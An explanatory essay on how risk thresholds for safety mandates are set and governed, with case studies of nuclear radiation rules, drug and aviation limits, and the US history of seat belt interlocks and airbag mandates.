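# Mandatory Safety Technologies: Population Health Gains and Trust in the Bodies That Set Risk Limits

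## What a safety mandate is and who decides how much risk is acceptable

A safety mandate is a legal duty to use, install or accept a safety measure. Anyone who ignores it faces a penalty or loses access to something, such as a school place or the right to sell cars. Examples include seat-belt laws, compulsory airbags and school vaccination rules. Governments adopt a mandate when they expect the measure to prevent more harm than it causes. The difference, counted across the population, is the measure's aggregate harm reduction.

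Most safety measures cause some harm. Vaccines occasionally trigger severe reactions, and early airbags killed some passengers who would otherwise have survived the crash. So before a mandate takes effect, someone has to decide how much harm from the measure itself is acceptable. That limit is the risk threshold, the level of risk above which the law does not allow a measure, product or activity. The threshold-setting body may be a legislature, a minister, an agency, a committee, a court or, where the state does not set a limit, a company.

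Safety mandates place duties on different people. A seat-belt law puts the duty on the user, who can break it but risks being stopped by the police. A rule that every new car must have automatic emergency braking puts the duty on the maker, and the buyer mostly notices it in the price. School vaccination rules work by restricting access, so the parents of an unvaccinated child may not be fined, but the school will not enrol the child. Mandates that bind users or restrict access often allow exemptions on medical, religious or personal grounds, while those that bind makers rarely offer buyers an exemption.

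### Two justifications

Lawmakers usually defend a mandate on one of two grounds. The first is preventing harm to others. For example, a car with poor brakes endangers pedestrians, and a child with measles can infect a classmate. The second is protecting people from themselves, which philosophers call paternalism. Seat belt laws are the standard example, because drivers who don't wear one mostly endanger themselves.

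In his 1859 essay *On Liberty*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's own good, physical or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant".

Few mandates are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden by Mill's harm principle. An unbelted passenger in the back seat can crush the person in front, and an injured motorcyclist takes up a hospital bed that other people pay for, so a law's defenders can nearly always find some harm to others. If every cost to taxpayers counts as harm, the principle forbids very little. Mill also meant the principle to apply only to adults. When the state protects a child, it overrules a parent, who is not the person at risk.

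The principle is even less useful when the safety measure itself injures people. A mandate then protects some people by exposing others to a small chance of harm they did not choose, and the moral dispute over compulsory vaccination centres on this.

### An invented example

Suppose a hazard kills 1,000 people a year in a country of 10 million. If everyone uses a safety measure, it prevents 400 of those deaths but causes 10 others, a net gain of 390 lives. Among the country's 1 million children, however, the hazard is rare and the measure is unusually dangerous, so it prevents 8 deaths and causes 9.

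| Group | Users | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved | Deaths caused per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 million | 8 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 9 million | 392 | 1 | 391 | 0.1 |
| Whole population | 10 million | 400 | 10 | 390 | 1 |

Whether the measure is acceptable depends on the threshold. It easily passes a test that requires a net gain overall, but fails one that requires that no group end up worse off, because children do. A third possible rule caps the deaths that the measure may cause at 1 per million users. The average across all users is exactly at that cap, but the rate among children is nine times the cap.

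If the measure protects only its user, the remedy is to exempt the children, which raises the net gain to 391 and lets the measure pass all three tests. But if the hazard is an infection that children pass to their grandparents, exempting them leads to more deaths among the old, and the body in charge has to choose between the groups.

Each rule has a weakness. The net-gain rule would permit almost any sacrifice of a small group if the total gain were large enough. The no-losers rule depends on how narrowly groups are defined, because some group nearly always loses if the groups are narrow enough (people with one rare allergy, for example). The cap does not account for benefits, so it would allow a useless measure that kills one person in two million but reject a measure that kills two per million while saving thousands.

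The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to bad data. The measure would fail the net-gain test only if it killed forty times as many people as estimated, but an eleventh death would break the cap. The verdict on children depends on the difference between 8 deaths prevented and 9 caused, which is too small to measure reliably. A cause that kills nine people in an average year will, by chance alone, kill fewer than six or more than twelve in about one year out of four. The 8 prevented deaths are even less certain, because they cannot be counted and have to be estimated.

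Trust, meaning the public's willingness to rely on a body, can affect how many lives a measure saves, because few measures reach everyone. Trustworthiness, or whether the body deserves that reliance, is a separate matter. If gains are proportional to uptake, the measure saves 273 lives a year at a voluntary uptake of 70 per cent. A mandate that lifts uptake to 90 per cent saves 78 more, for a total of 351. The additional lives saved are among 2 million people who would not have used the measure by choice. It prevents 80 deaths in this group but causes the deaths of 2 people whom the law compelled to use it.

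Suppose some of them resent the mandate, and the country also has a voluntary measure that would save 1,000 lives a year at full uptake. If resentment cuts uptake of that measure by 5 percentage points, 50 more people die each year, and the mandate's net gain falls from 78 lives to 28. If uptake falls by more than 7.8 points, the mandate causes more deaths than it prevents, even though the figures for the compulsory measure itself still look good. This is one form of crowding out, in which people become less willing to do something voluntarily once the state makes it, or something like it, compulsory.

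The size of such a spillover has to be measured, and in any given country it could be zero. The effect could also go in the opposite direction if a mandate makes the whole category of precaution seem normal. But if the voluntary measure had been worth 2,000 lives, a drop of only 3.9 points would have cancelled the gain, and a drop of that size is easy to miss or to blame on something else.

### Who estimates the risk and who accepts it

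Setting a threshold involves risk assessment and risk acceptance. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. In the example, it produces the figures 400, 10, 8 and 9, and better data would improve these estimates. Risk acceptance is the judgement that harm of that size is tolerable, given what people get in return and who bears the harm. Choosing between the three rules requires this judgement, however good the data are.

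*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, and helped found quantitative risk analysis. Many of the methods regulators now use to answer that question were developed for nuclear power, medicines and aviation. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Eva Behrens and Özcan compared these industries, along with food, and found a common division of labour in which government agencies define the acceptable level of risk, while companies do most of the assessment and have to demonstrate that they meet that level.

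The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members the president appoints, decides how much risk is acceptable in US nuclear power. Its best-known limit, set in a 1986 policy statement and restated in the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, is that the risk of fatal cancer to people near a normally operating plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from all other causes. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, that allows an extra risk of about one in 5,000. The 0.1 per cent figure does not follow from physics or medicine. Many industry commenters at the time thought 1 per cent more appropriate, but the commission disagreed.

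Regulators working from the same science accept different amounts of risk. According to Behrens and Özcan, US operators must show that each reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year, while France's limit is ten times lower. A hundred reactors exactly at the US limit would have about one case of core damage per century.

Britain sorts risks into bands. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that its nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes this as a balance between safety and the benefits people would otherwise forgo, and makes allowance for risks that offend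 a society's sense of fairness. The numbers matter less in Britain than in the United States because the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides much case by case, judging what is reasonable at each site.

For medicines, the central judgement is not expressed as a number. A company runs the trials and submits the evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the drug is safe. Because every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) calls this decision an "informed judgment". The agency tolerates less risk in a preventive medicine because the people taking it may be healthy. It can also approve a drug only for the subgroup in which the benefits outweigh the risks, which is the remedy that exempts the children in the invented example. For infectious diseases, it also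 weighs transmission to other people.

Regulators do set numerical limits in some narrow cases. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA issues guidance on DNA-mutating pharma impurities* (2015) reports that the limit for contaminants that can cause mutations is about one additional cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime of exposure for marketed drugs, and about one per million for drugs in early development. Regulators can more easily cap the risk from an impurity than the risk from a drug, because an impurity has no benefit to the patient to weigh against its risk.

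FDA approval also only permits a product's use. The FDA acknowledges a tension between its own judgment, which covers the intended patients as a whole, and the decision that a doctor and patient make about one case. When another body makes an approved product compulsory, the doctor and patient can decide against it only where an exemption applies. A risk threshold that was adequate for a voluntary product may not be adequate for a mandate, and the agency that set it may never have considered the difference.

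In aviation, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which explains how manufacturers can show that an airplane's systems meet the agency's safety rule. The manufacturer does the analysis, and the agency decides whether the systems comply.

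The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure rests on rough estimates. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set one per 10 million hours as the most that all such faults together should cause. Checking that total against every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

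If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has roughly a 9 per cent chance of ever happening in that fleet, which fits the FAA's description in words of a failure that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of the type. The agency calls its figures "guidelines for acceptable risk" and does not rely on the calculation alone. It can accept a calculated probability of up to about three times the limit, but a design that meets the limit can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can occur. As a rule, no single fault may bring down the airplane, however unlikely it is. The agency does not think that anyone can yet quantify pilot error well enough to include it in the calculation.

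The Concorde calculation combines risk assessment with risk acceptance. The accident rate and the guess of one-tenth are rough assessments. The decision that systems faults should be no more dangerous than they already were is acceptance, and British officials made it on behalf of everyone who has flown since. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that such decisions belong to the public, not to engineers or to companies that certify themselves. It calls for open deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems, which no major jurisdiction had held by April 2026.

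### How a threshold-setting body can fail

Governance risk is the chance that the body deciding how much risk is acceptable for other people makes mistakes, serves special interests, falls under political control or stops working. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The most obvious problem is that the body setting the limit can make a mistake. It may estimate the risk wrongly, or set its threshold without noticing a group that bears most of the harm. It can also be too cautious. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, has described nuclear workers who put on full protective gear and respirators to avoid a small dose of radiation. They move more slowly, and the heat stress may hurt them more than the dose would have.

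A regulatory body is captured when it serves the industry it regulates or some other special interest. Industry usually knows most about the hazard, so its participation in setting limits is weak evidence of capture. The NRC's history of its safety goals lists early proposals from its own advisory committee and from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company. The FAA based its latest rule on the recommendations of advisory working groups. A better test is to compare what the industry asked for with what it got. On the cancer goal, the NRC chose a limit ten times stricter than many industry commenters wanted.

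Political control is harder to judge, because elected leaders are supposed to direct policy. One current example is ALARA, a rule that requires anyone in the United States who handles radioactive material to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", not merely under the legal dose limit. In 2025 President Trump, who wants to quadruple nuclear energy production, ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to "adopt science-based radiation limits". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the commission proposed keeping the dose limits but replacing ALARA with a graded scheme, with stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the commission was still preparing to abandon ALARA in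 late August.

The science behind ALARA is unsettled. The rule rests on a model in which any dose of radiation, however small, adds some cancer risk. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at doses below a few hundred millirem, researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. (A chest X-ray is about 10 millirem.) When researchers can't measure a risk well, the decision depends more on judgment about how much risk to accept, so outside pressure on the body that makes that judgment matters more.

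The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the limits for workers and the public would stay the same. That defence has some merit, and Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the requirement can be hard to regulate, though she had expected the commission to define "reasonable" and keep the principle. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to a less visible change in the same proposal, which would raise a plant's emissions standard from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the property line. The cap on public exposure is 100 millirem a year.

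The United States allows workers 5,000 millirem of radiation a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC once considered adopting the lower figure but decided that the change was not worth its cost, because workers were already receiving less than that. ALARA was in force at the time, so removing it also removes part of the argument for the higher limit. This is presumably why Higley, who likes some of the proposal, said that the country may now need to move towards the international figure. This doesn't prove that the new rules would harm anyone. The nuclear industry's trade association says that it will go on reducing doses, and companies have a financial reason to do so because working in high-radiation areas is expensive. But a president with a production target started the review, and people who doubt the result cannot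 easily tell how much of it is based on science.

Indecision is the failure that draws the least attention. A committee may lose its quorum, or a legislature may argue for years, while people keep dying from the hazard at the old rate. In the invented country, 78 more people die for each year the mandate is delayed. If the measure cannot be sold at all without approval, the 273 people whom voluntary use would have saved die each year. A cautious official has a strong reason to wait, because the 10 people the measure kills can be identified and those who die because of a delay cannot. Behrens and Özcan found that several high-risk industries got their thresholds late, often only after an accident that made the news. The US Congress passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

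## Seat belts and airbags in the United States

The US government has required seat belts in new cars under a rule it issued in 1967, and airbags in every new car, van and light truck since the 1999 model year. Most of the argument in the thirty years between concerned one regulation, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in the Department of Transportation that writes safety standards for cars, set the thresholds. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court opinion that preserved the airbag rule, counted about 60 official notices in which the agency imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded a requirement for automatic crash protection.

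### The ignition interlock

Few Americans wore the seat belts that the 1967 rule required in their cars. From January 1972, NHTSA therefore required carmakers to install either a system that protected people without any action on their part, or a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in the front seat had not buckled up. Nearly all carmakers chose the light and buzzer. Drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt behind them, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not slide back into its reel.

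From August 1973, car makers had to provide either automatic protection or an ignition interlock, and most chose the interlock. It was harder to bypass than the previous device because the engine would not start until the driver sat down and then pulled out or latched the belt.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a National Academies review of these devices, reports that NHTSA had funded only one trial of the interlock beforehand, and that the trial used rental cars. Renters wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in ordinary cars, about 50 per cent in cars with a buzzer and 56 per cent in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the renters said they would disconnect the system in their own car. People rarely disable the equipment in a rental car, so the trial was a poor guide to what owners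 would do. An earlier study by an insurers' institute had found that the buzzer made no detectable difference to belt use in privately owned cars.

On the road, the interlock did much better than the trial had suggested. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found 59 per cent of drivers of 1974 models wearing a belt, against 28 per cent of drivers of 1973 models with buzzers. A NHTSA survey in 19 cities found 67 and 28 per cent. Comparing model years is a weak design, because people who buy the newest cars may differ from other drivers. Still, belt use in 1972 cars with and without buzzers differed by only two points, and a jump of 30 points or more in a single year is hard to explain without the interlock. The gain shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it.

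Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, and Congress responded in October 1974 with the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which barred any safety standard that required an interlock or let makers comply by installing one. The act also limited buzzers to eight seconds and gave Congress a veto over any future rule that makers could satisfy with something other than seat belts. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the act a renewal of the national commitment to highway safety and noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before.

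NHTSA replaced the interlock with a warning light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. Its researchers made 5,429 observations of drivers leaving the Phoenix airport in rental cars, and found that 13.1 per cent wore lap and shoulder belts with the new reminder, compared with 12.8 per cent with no reminder. Congress had replaced a device that doubled belt use, at least for a while, with one that had no measurable effect. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the choice of four to eight seconds, which was still the standard in 2004.

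Congress rewrote *Title 49, §30124* of the U.S. Code in 2012 and dropped its limit on buzzers, according to the notes on govinfo, the federal government's document site. But the section still bars safety standards from requiring a belt interlock.

Nobody seems to have measured trust in NHTSA before and after the interlock. The Transportation Research Board blamed hasty introduction and poor evaluation for turning the public against the technology, and found that both the agency and the carmakers were still wary of intrusive devices thirty years later. The closest measure of public attitudes is a 1978 national survey. Respondents preferred, by two to one, a government requirement for automatic protection in new cars to policies that force people's behaviour, such as interlocks or belt laws with fines. Only a quarter said they wore belts all or most of the time, and many of the others thought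 belts were dangerous. A single survey about policies, taken four years after the ban, cannot show a fall in trust, but it suggests that Americans minded being forced to buckle up more than they minded the government regulating cars.

### The airbag rule, issued and withdrawn

NHTSA had meant the interlock as a stopgap. It wanted passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. These included airbags and the automatic belt, which is fixed to the door and wraps around the occupant when the door closes.

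In 1972 NHTSA ordered passive restraints for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. It later delayed the deadline by a year, and in December 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, suspended the requirement. Coleman accepted that the devices were technically and economically feasible but thought the public would resist them, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to get people used to the idea. Brock Adams, who succeeded him within weeks, thought the demonstration unnecessary. In 1977 Adams ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by the 1984 model year, leaving each maker to choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it had lowered that estimate to 9,000 by 1980.

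In February 1981 Ronald Reagan's new transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule because the car industry was in financial trouble, and NHTSA rescinded it that autumn.

The agency's official reason for dropping the mandate had some merit. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent, nearly all of a type that owners could unhook and leave unhooked. NHTSA said that it could no longer count on even a five-point rise in belt use in return for about $1 billion. It also feared that people who had paid for useless equipment would turn against safety rules in general, "poisoning" public sentiment towards later improvements. This is the same spillover as in the previous section's invented example, but here the regulator gave it as a reason to drop a mandate.

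State Farm, a car insurer, sued. Insurers pay for crash injuries, so they had as clear a financial interest in keeping the rule as carmakers had in ending it. In June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered, or even mentioned in its explanation, the obvious alternative. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still believed were effective.

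The court split five to four on the automatic belts. The best evidence came from Volkswagen Rabbits, whose drivers wore ordinary belts 34 per cent of the time and automatic ones 84 per cent. But the Rabbits with automatic belts also had an interlock, and their owners had chosen to buy them, so White left it to the agency to judge how far the result would carry over to other cars. He thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt protects people who would forget to fasten an ordinary one, unless they take the trouble to unhook it. In NHTSA's own surveys, only 20 to 40 per cent of people were opposed to wearing belts, and a larger share forgot them or found them a bother.

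Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency had explained itself well enough. He added that its change of view seemed to follow from the election, which he called "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits. He was right that voters are entitled to a government that weighs safety against cost differently from the last one. White's opinion allows this but requires a new administration to give reasons that fit the evidence, including evidence it inherited, which makes political control easier to see. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will have to defend its proposal to drop ALARA, its rule on minimising radiation doses, in the same way if anyone takes it to court.

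Both Coleman in 1976 and NHTSA in 1981 gave public resentment as a reason to hold back, but surveys available then or soon afterwards suggested that the public was more receptive. In one, 38 per cent of respondents said they would welcome automatic belts and another 25 per cent said they would tolerate them. NHTSA did not mention this when it rescinded the rule. People may overstate their support for a device they have not yet had to pay for. Still, officials who had seen how much the public hated the interlock seem to have expected the same reaction to devices that did not stop the car from starting. No poll appears to have measured how the reversals affected confidence in NHTSA.

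### The 1984 bargain and what belt laws did

Elizabeth Dole, Lewis's successor, reinstated the rule in 1984. Carmakers would have to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year and have them in every car by the 1990 model year. Unusually, the requirement might lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt-use laws by April 1989.

This gave car makers a reason to lobby for laws requiring their customers to wear seat belts. They set up Traffic Safety Now, which campaigned for these laws state by state. The makers hoped the laws would replace their own duty to install restraints, but they missed the target and had to install them anyway. The belt laws stayed, and by 1992 they covered 93 per cent of the population. The makers got much less than they had asked for, which is evidence against regulatory capture.

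Makers first met the new requirement with automatic belts, many of them shoulder belts that ran along a motorised track above the door. The lap belt was still manual, and people who forgot to fasten it could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. The devices were also clumsy and unreliable, so within a few years the industry had turned to airbags combined with ordinary belts. In 1991 Congress ended the choice between automatic belts and airbags by requiring airbags for both front seats in every new car, van and light truck by the 1999 model year.

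Observed belt use rose from below 20 per cent in the 1970s to 75 per cent in 2002, and the Transportation Research Board attributes most of the increase to seat belt laws and their enforcement. Earlier advertising campaigns had achieved little. Primary laws let the police stop a driver for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws let them ticket the driver for it only after a stop for something else. In 2002, use averaged 80 per cent in states with primary laws and 69 per cent in other states. Fines also mattered, with use about six percentage points higher in states where a ticket cost $30 or more.

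Comparisons like these do not separate the effect of the law from other differences between states such as California and New Hampshire, which has never had a belt law for adults. The better studies follow each state over time. States passed their laws at different times between 1983 and 1997, so Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, could test whether deaths per mile driven fell more in a state that had just passed a law than in other states in the same years. They allowed for each state's usual death rate and for national trends. Deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5.9 per cent under primary laws and 4.0 per cent under secondary ones.

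This design can give misleading results when a law's effect grows over time, because states that passed laws early then distort the comparison for states that passed them late. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original result, added 22 more years of data and applied a newer method that avoids this problem. They found that primary laws still reduced death rates by 5 to 9 per cent. Before adoption, death rates in states that passed a primary law followed the same trend as elsewhere. They then fell by about 5 per cent in the year the law took effect and were more than 8 per cent lower four or more years later. The effect of secondary laws was weaker and almost disappeared with the newer method.

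The case for primary laws is strong, but it is less settled that states save many more lives by upgrading from secondary laws, as they are usually advised to do. Anderson and colleagues found clear reductions in deaths when they grouped all primary laws together, but little further reduction when they looked separately at the 27 states that upgraded later. The largest estimates come from the eight states that began with a primary law.

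### Whether belted drivers take more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel safer drive less carefully, for example by going faster or setting out in worse weather. Economists call this risk compensation. If he is right, a belt law could save people inside cars while endangering people outside them. Whether a belt law is paternalism or a transfer of harm to other people depends largely on this claim.

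Peltzman's theory implies that deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles should rise after a state passes a belt law. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Anderson and colleagues' main estimates, which run up to 2019, also showed no effect for any type of belt law.

Their footnotes contain some exceptions. When they gave populous states more weight, upgrading to a primary law was associated with a rise in deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions of the analysis. In two further versions, which measured proportional changes in death rates, one type of law was associated with such a rise, though one of these associations disappeared when the data ran to 2019. Running many versions will produce some positive results by chance, but three out of four in one group is hard to dismiss entirely. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists are also only a proxy for careless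 driving, since a driver who speeds a little more because of the belt may hit a tree instead.

Evans (2004), in *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, estimates that wearing a belt reduces a driver's risk of death by 42 per cent. If a law raises belt use from 40 to 60 per cent, and the new users crash as often as everyone else, deaths should fall by about 10 per cent. The measured fall under primary laws is 5 to 9 per cent. Risk compensation could account for this small gap. Another possible explanation is that the most reckless drivers are probably the last to obey a belt law, which would also help explain why Cohen and Einav found that belt use saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. Either way, risk compensation is too small to cancel the benefit.

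### How airbags killed children and small adults

A frontal airbag has to inflate in the instant between detection of a crash and the occupant starting to move forward, so its surface can reach about 150 mph. An occupant sitting well back meets a bag that has already inflated, but one leaning on the dashboard takes its full force. Evans points out that without the airbag, that person might have hit the interior at 10 mph.

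The force an airbag needs depends on whom it has to stop. Standard 208 required makers to protect a dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. The dummy wore no belt because passive restraints were meant to protect people who did not buckle up. Stopping an unbelted man of that size before he reached the steering wheel took a large bag and a fast inflator. The original standard did not also require a test with a child or a small woman sitting close to the bag. The level of risk accepted for small people therefore resulted from a test designed around a larger person, and nobody openly decided how many people airbags might kill.

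Engineers had known of the danger since the 1970s, when they named it "out of position". General Motors sold a small fleet of airbag cars between 1973 and 1976, and the bags killed two people, one of them an unbelted child who had been thrown forward by braking. Most of the later child deaths happened the same way. Passenger airbags had killed 183 children by the end of 2008. Of these children, 138 were unrestrained or wrongly restrained, and in 115 of those cases the driver had braked before the crash.

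Those figures come from NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), for which investigators examined each crash individually. It also lists babies in rear-facing seats, which hold a baby's head close to the dashboard. Of the first 21 who died, 19 were in crashes that changed the car's speed by 17 mph or less. In nine of the 21 deaths, an adult had buckled both the seat and the baby correctly.

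| Side of the car | Lives saved (estimate) | Adults killed by the bag | Children killed by the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 23,127 | 92 | 8 |
| Front passenger | 5,117 | 13 | 183 |
| Total | 28,244 | 105 | 191 |

These totals run to 1 January 2009. Overall, airbags saved about 95 people for each person they were known to have killed. The ratio was about 230 to one on the driver's side and 26 to one on the passenger's side, where the evidence of benefit covers only passengers aged 13 and over. Limited early crash data suggested that younger children were more likely to die in a car with a passenger airbag than in one without. Like the measure in the invented country, the mandate easily passed a test of net gain but failed one requiring that no group end up worse off.

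Evans reports that 58 of the 77 drivers killed by July 2003 were women, and 28 of those women were no taller than 62 inches. NHTSA's final count of 92 drivers includes at least 58 who were not wearing a belt, the people for whom the government had required automatic protection.

NHTSA's count of 296 deaths caused by airbags is a minimum, because it includes only crashes that the person would otherwise have survived easily. Evans notes that about 40,000 people had died in seats where the airbag deployed, and thinks it absurd to suppose that the bag killed none of them. In a severe crash, investigators usually cannot tell whether it did. The undercount does not undermine the estimate of net lives saved, which comes from comparing death rates with and without airbags and so already includes any uncounted deaths. It means that airbags killed more than 296 people and also saved correspondingly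 more.

### The redesign

By November 1996 NHTSA was describing its position as "a serious dilemma". It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, but its investigators had linked them to the deaths of 31 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger. The balance was much worse for passenger airbags, which had saved an estimated 164 people and been linked to 32 deaths. Manufacturers were adding them to millions of cars a year.

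The agency first ordered blunter warning labels in cars and told parents to put children in the back. It also let owners in certain risk groups have a switch fitted to turn the airbag off, including people who had to carry a baby in the front seat and drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel.

To let makers bring in weaker bags quickly, NHTSA then allowed them to certify a car on a sled, which imitates a crash without destroying the car, instead of in the barrier test with the unbelted dummy. Makers began to reduce the force of their bags with the 1998 models. A later rule, which covered all passenger vehicles by the 2007 model year, required more sophisticated airbags. In *Airbags*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Mueller explains that these adjust when weight sensors detect a small person or a child seat. Cars must now pass tests with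 belted and unbelted dummies of several sizes at a range of speeds. A gentler bag may protect a large unbelted man less well, and Evans cited preliminary data suggesting that the newer bags were somewhat less effective.

Deaths from airbags peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to 12 in 2004, even though the number of cars with airbags kept growing. Airbags killed two people in 2007 and one in 2008, and NHTSA (2010) then stopped publishing regular counts.

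Changes to airbags and to how children rode in cars both seem to have reduced the number of children killed by passenger airbags. Per million cars on the road each year, these airbags killed 0.54 children in 1995 models, 0.23 in 1997 models and 0.07 in 1998 models, the first with weaker airbags. By the end of 2008, they had killed no children in models from 2004 onwards. Child deaths from passenger airbags also fell in the 1995 cars, whose airbags still had their original force, from 15 in the year to August 1998 to seven the next year and four the year after that. Scrapping cannot explain so steep a fall in cars that were three to five years old. Most likely, parents had moved their children to the back seat, where no frontal airbag could reach them, or were buckling them up properly.

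The public's quick response to safety officials' advice is the only hint of how the airbag deaths affected trust, since no before-and-after measurement seems to exist. People who had stopped believing the officials would probably not have acted so quickly, although parents may have been responding more to news reports of dead children than to NHTSA. Buyers had not turned against airbags before the crisis either. Over half of the new cars sold in 1992 had at least one, years before the law required them.

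Redesign did not remove every risk. Inflators made by the Japanese company Takata could rupture and throw metal into the car, and Mueller attributes 23 confirmed US deaths to them. By 2022 the recall, the largest in American history, had reached about 67 million vehicles, some 6 million of which still had the old parts. These deaths came from a manufacturing defect, so a better test dummy would not have prevented them. But they do show a drawback of placing the duty on makers, because buyers could not refuse the device and many did not know theirs was faulty.

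### How good the forecasts were

NHTSA now credits frontal airbags with saving 70,059 lives through 2019, including 4,330 that year, according to Mueller. An older figure of about 50,000 through 2017 is still cited. Two more years at the 2019 rate would account for fewer than 9,000 of the roughly 20,000 additional lives, so most of the difference must come from a change in method.

Estimates of the lives airbags save are calculated from the number of deaths. Mueller gives the reduction in a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash as 29 per cent. For every 71 drivers who die in such crashes in cars with airbags, about 100 would have died without them, so 29 are counted as saved. If D people died and the device cuts the risk by a fraction e, the number saved is D × e/(1 − e). The result depends heavily on e, which analysts have to estimate by comparing crashes in similar cars. No one can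 identify the people who survived because of an airbag, although investigators have files on most of those known to have been killed by one.

In 2019, when most cars had airbags, they saved a little over a third of the 12,000 lives a year that NHTSA had forecast in 1977. Evans, who spent his career as a researcher at General Motors, considers the forecast clearly refuted. He notes that deaths among drivers and front passengers barely changed between 1994 and 2002, while the share of drivers with an airbag rose from 13 to 60 per cent. The comparison is crude because Americans were also driving more each year, but a saving as large as the forecast would have been hard to miss.

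Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, checked the regulator's 1984 airbag estimates against later evidence, which regulators seldom do. The model behind the 1984 rule broke down when they entered values for 1997. They then put the 1984 assumptions into a newer model built on real crash data and on the costs of airbags that engineers had taken apart. Those assumptions made airbags look more cost-effective than they turned out to be. The regulator's three main errors were overestimating how well airbags work, overestimating how many people would be killed or injured without them, and underestimating how many people would wear ordinary seat belts.

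All three errors favoured the mandate. The 1984 decision itself partly caused the third, because Dole's condition set off the campaign for belt laws, and airbags prevent fewer deaths when more people wear belts. By Mueller's figures, a belt alone halves the risk of death in a frontal crash, and a belt with an airbag cuts it by 61 per cent, so for a belted person the airbag removes only about a fifth of the remaining risk.

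Thompson and colleagues still concluded that airbags are "a reasonable investment in safety". Graham had co-written a 1983 article attacking the decision to rescind the rule, so the finding that its benefits had been overestimated went against the position he had taken.

Evans was more critical. He put the cost of the airbags on American roads in July 2003 at $54 billion, spread it over ten years, and added the cost of replacing deployed airbags. He estimated that driver airbags cost twice as much as their benefits were worth, and passenger airbags more than eight times as much.

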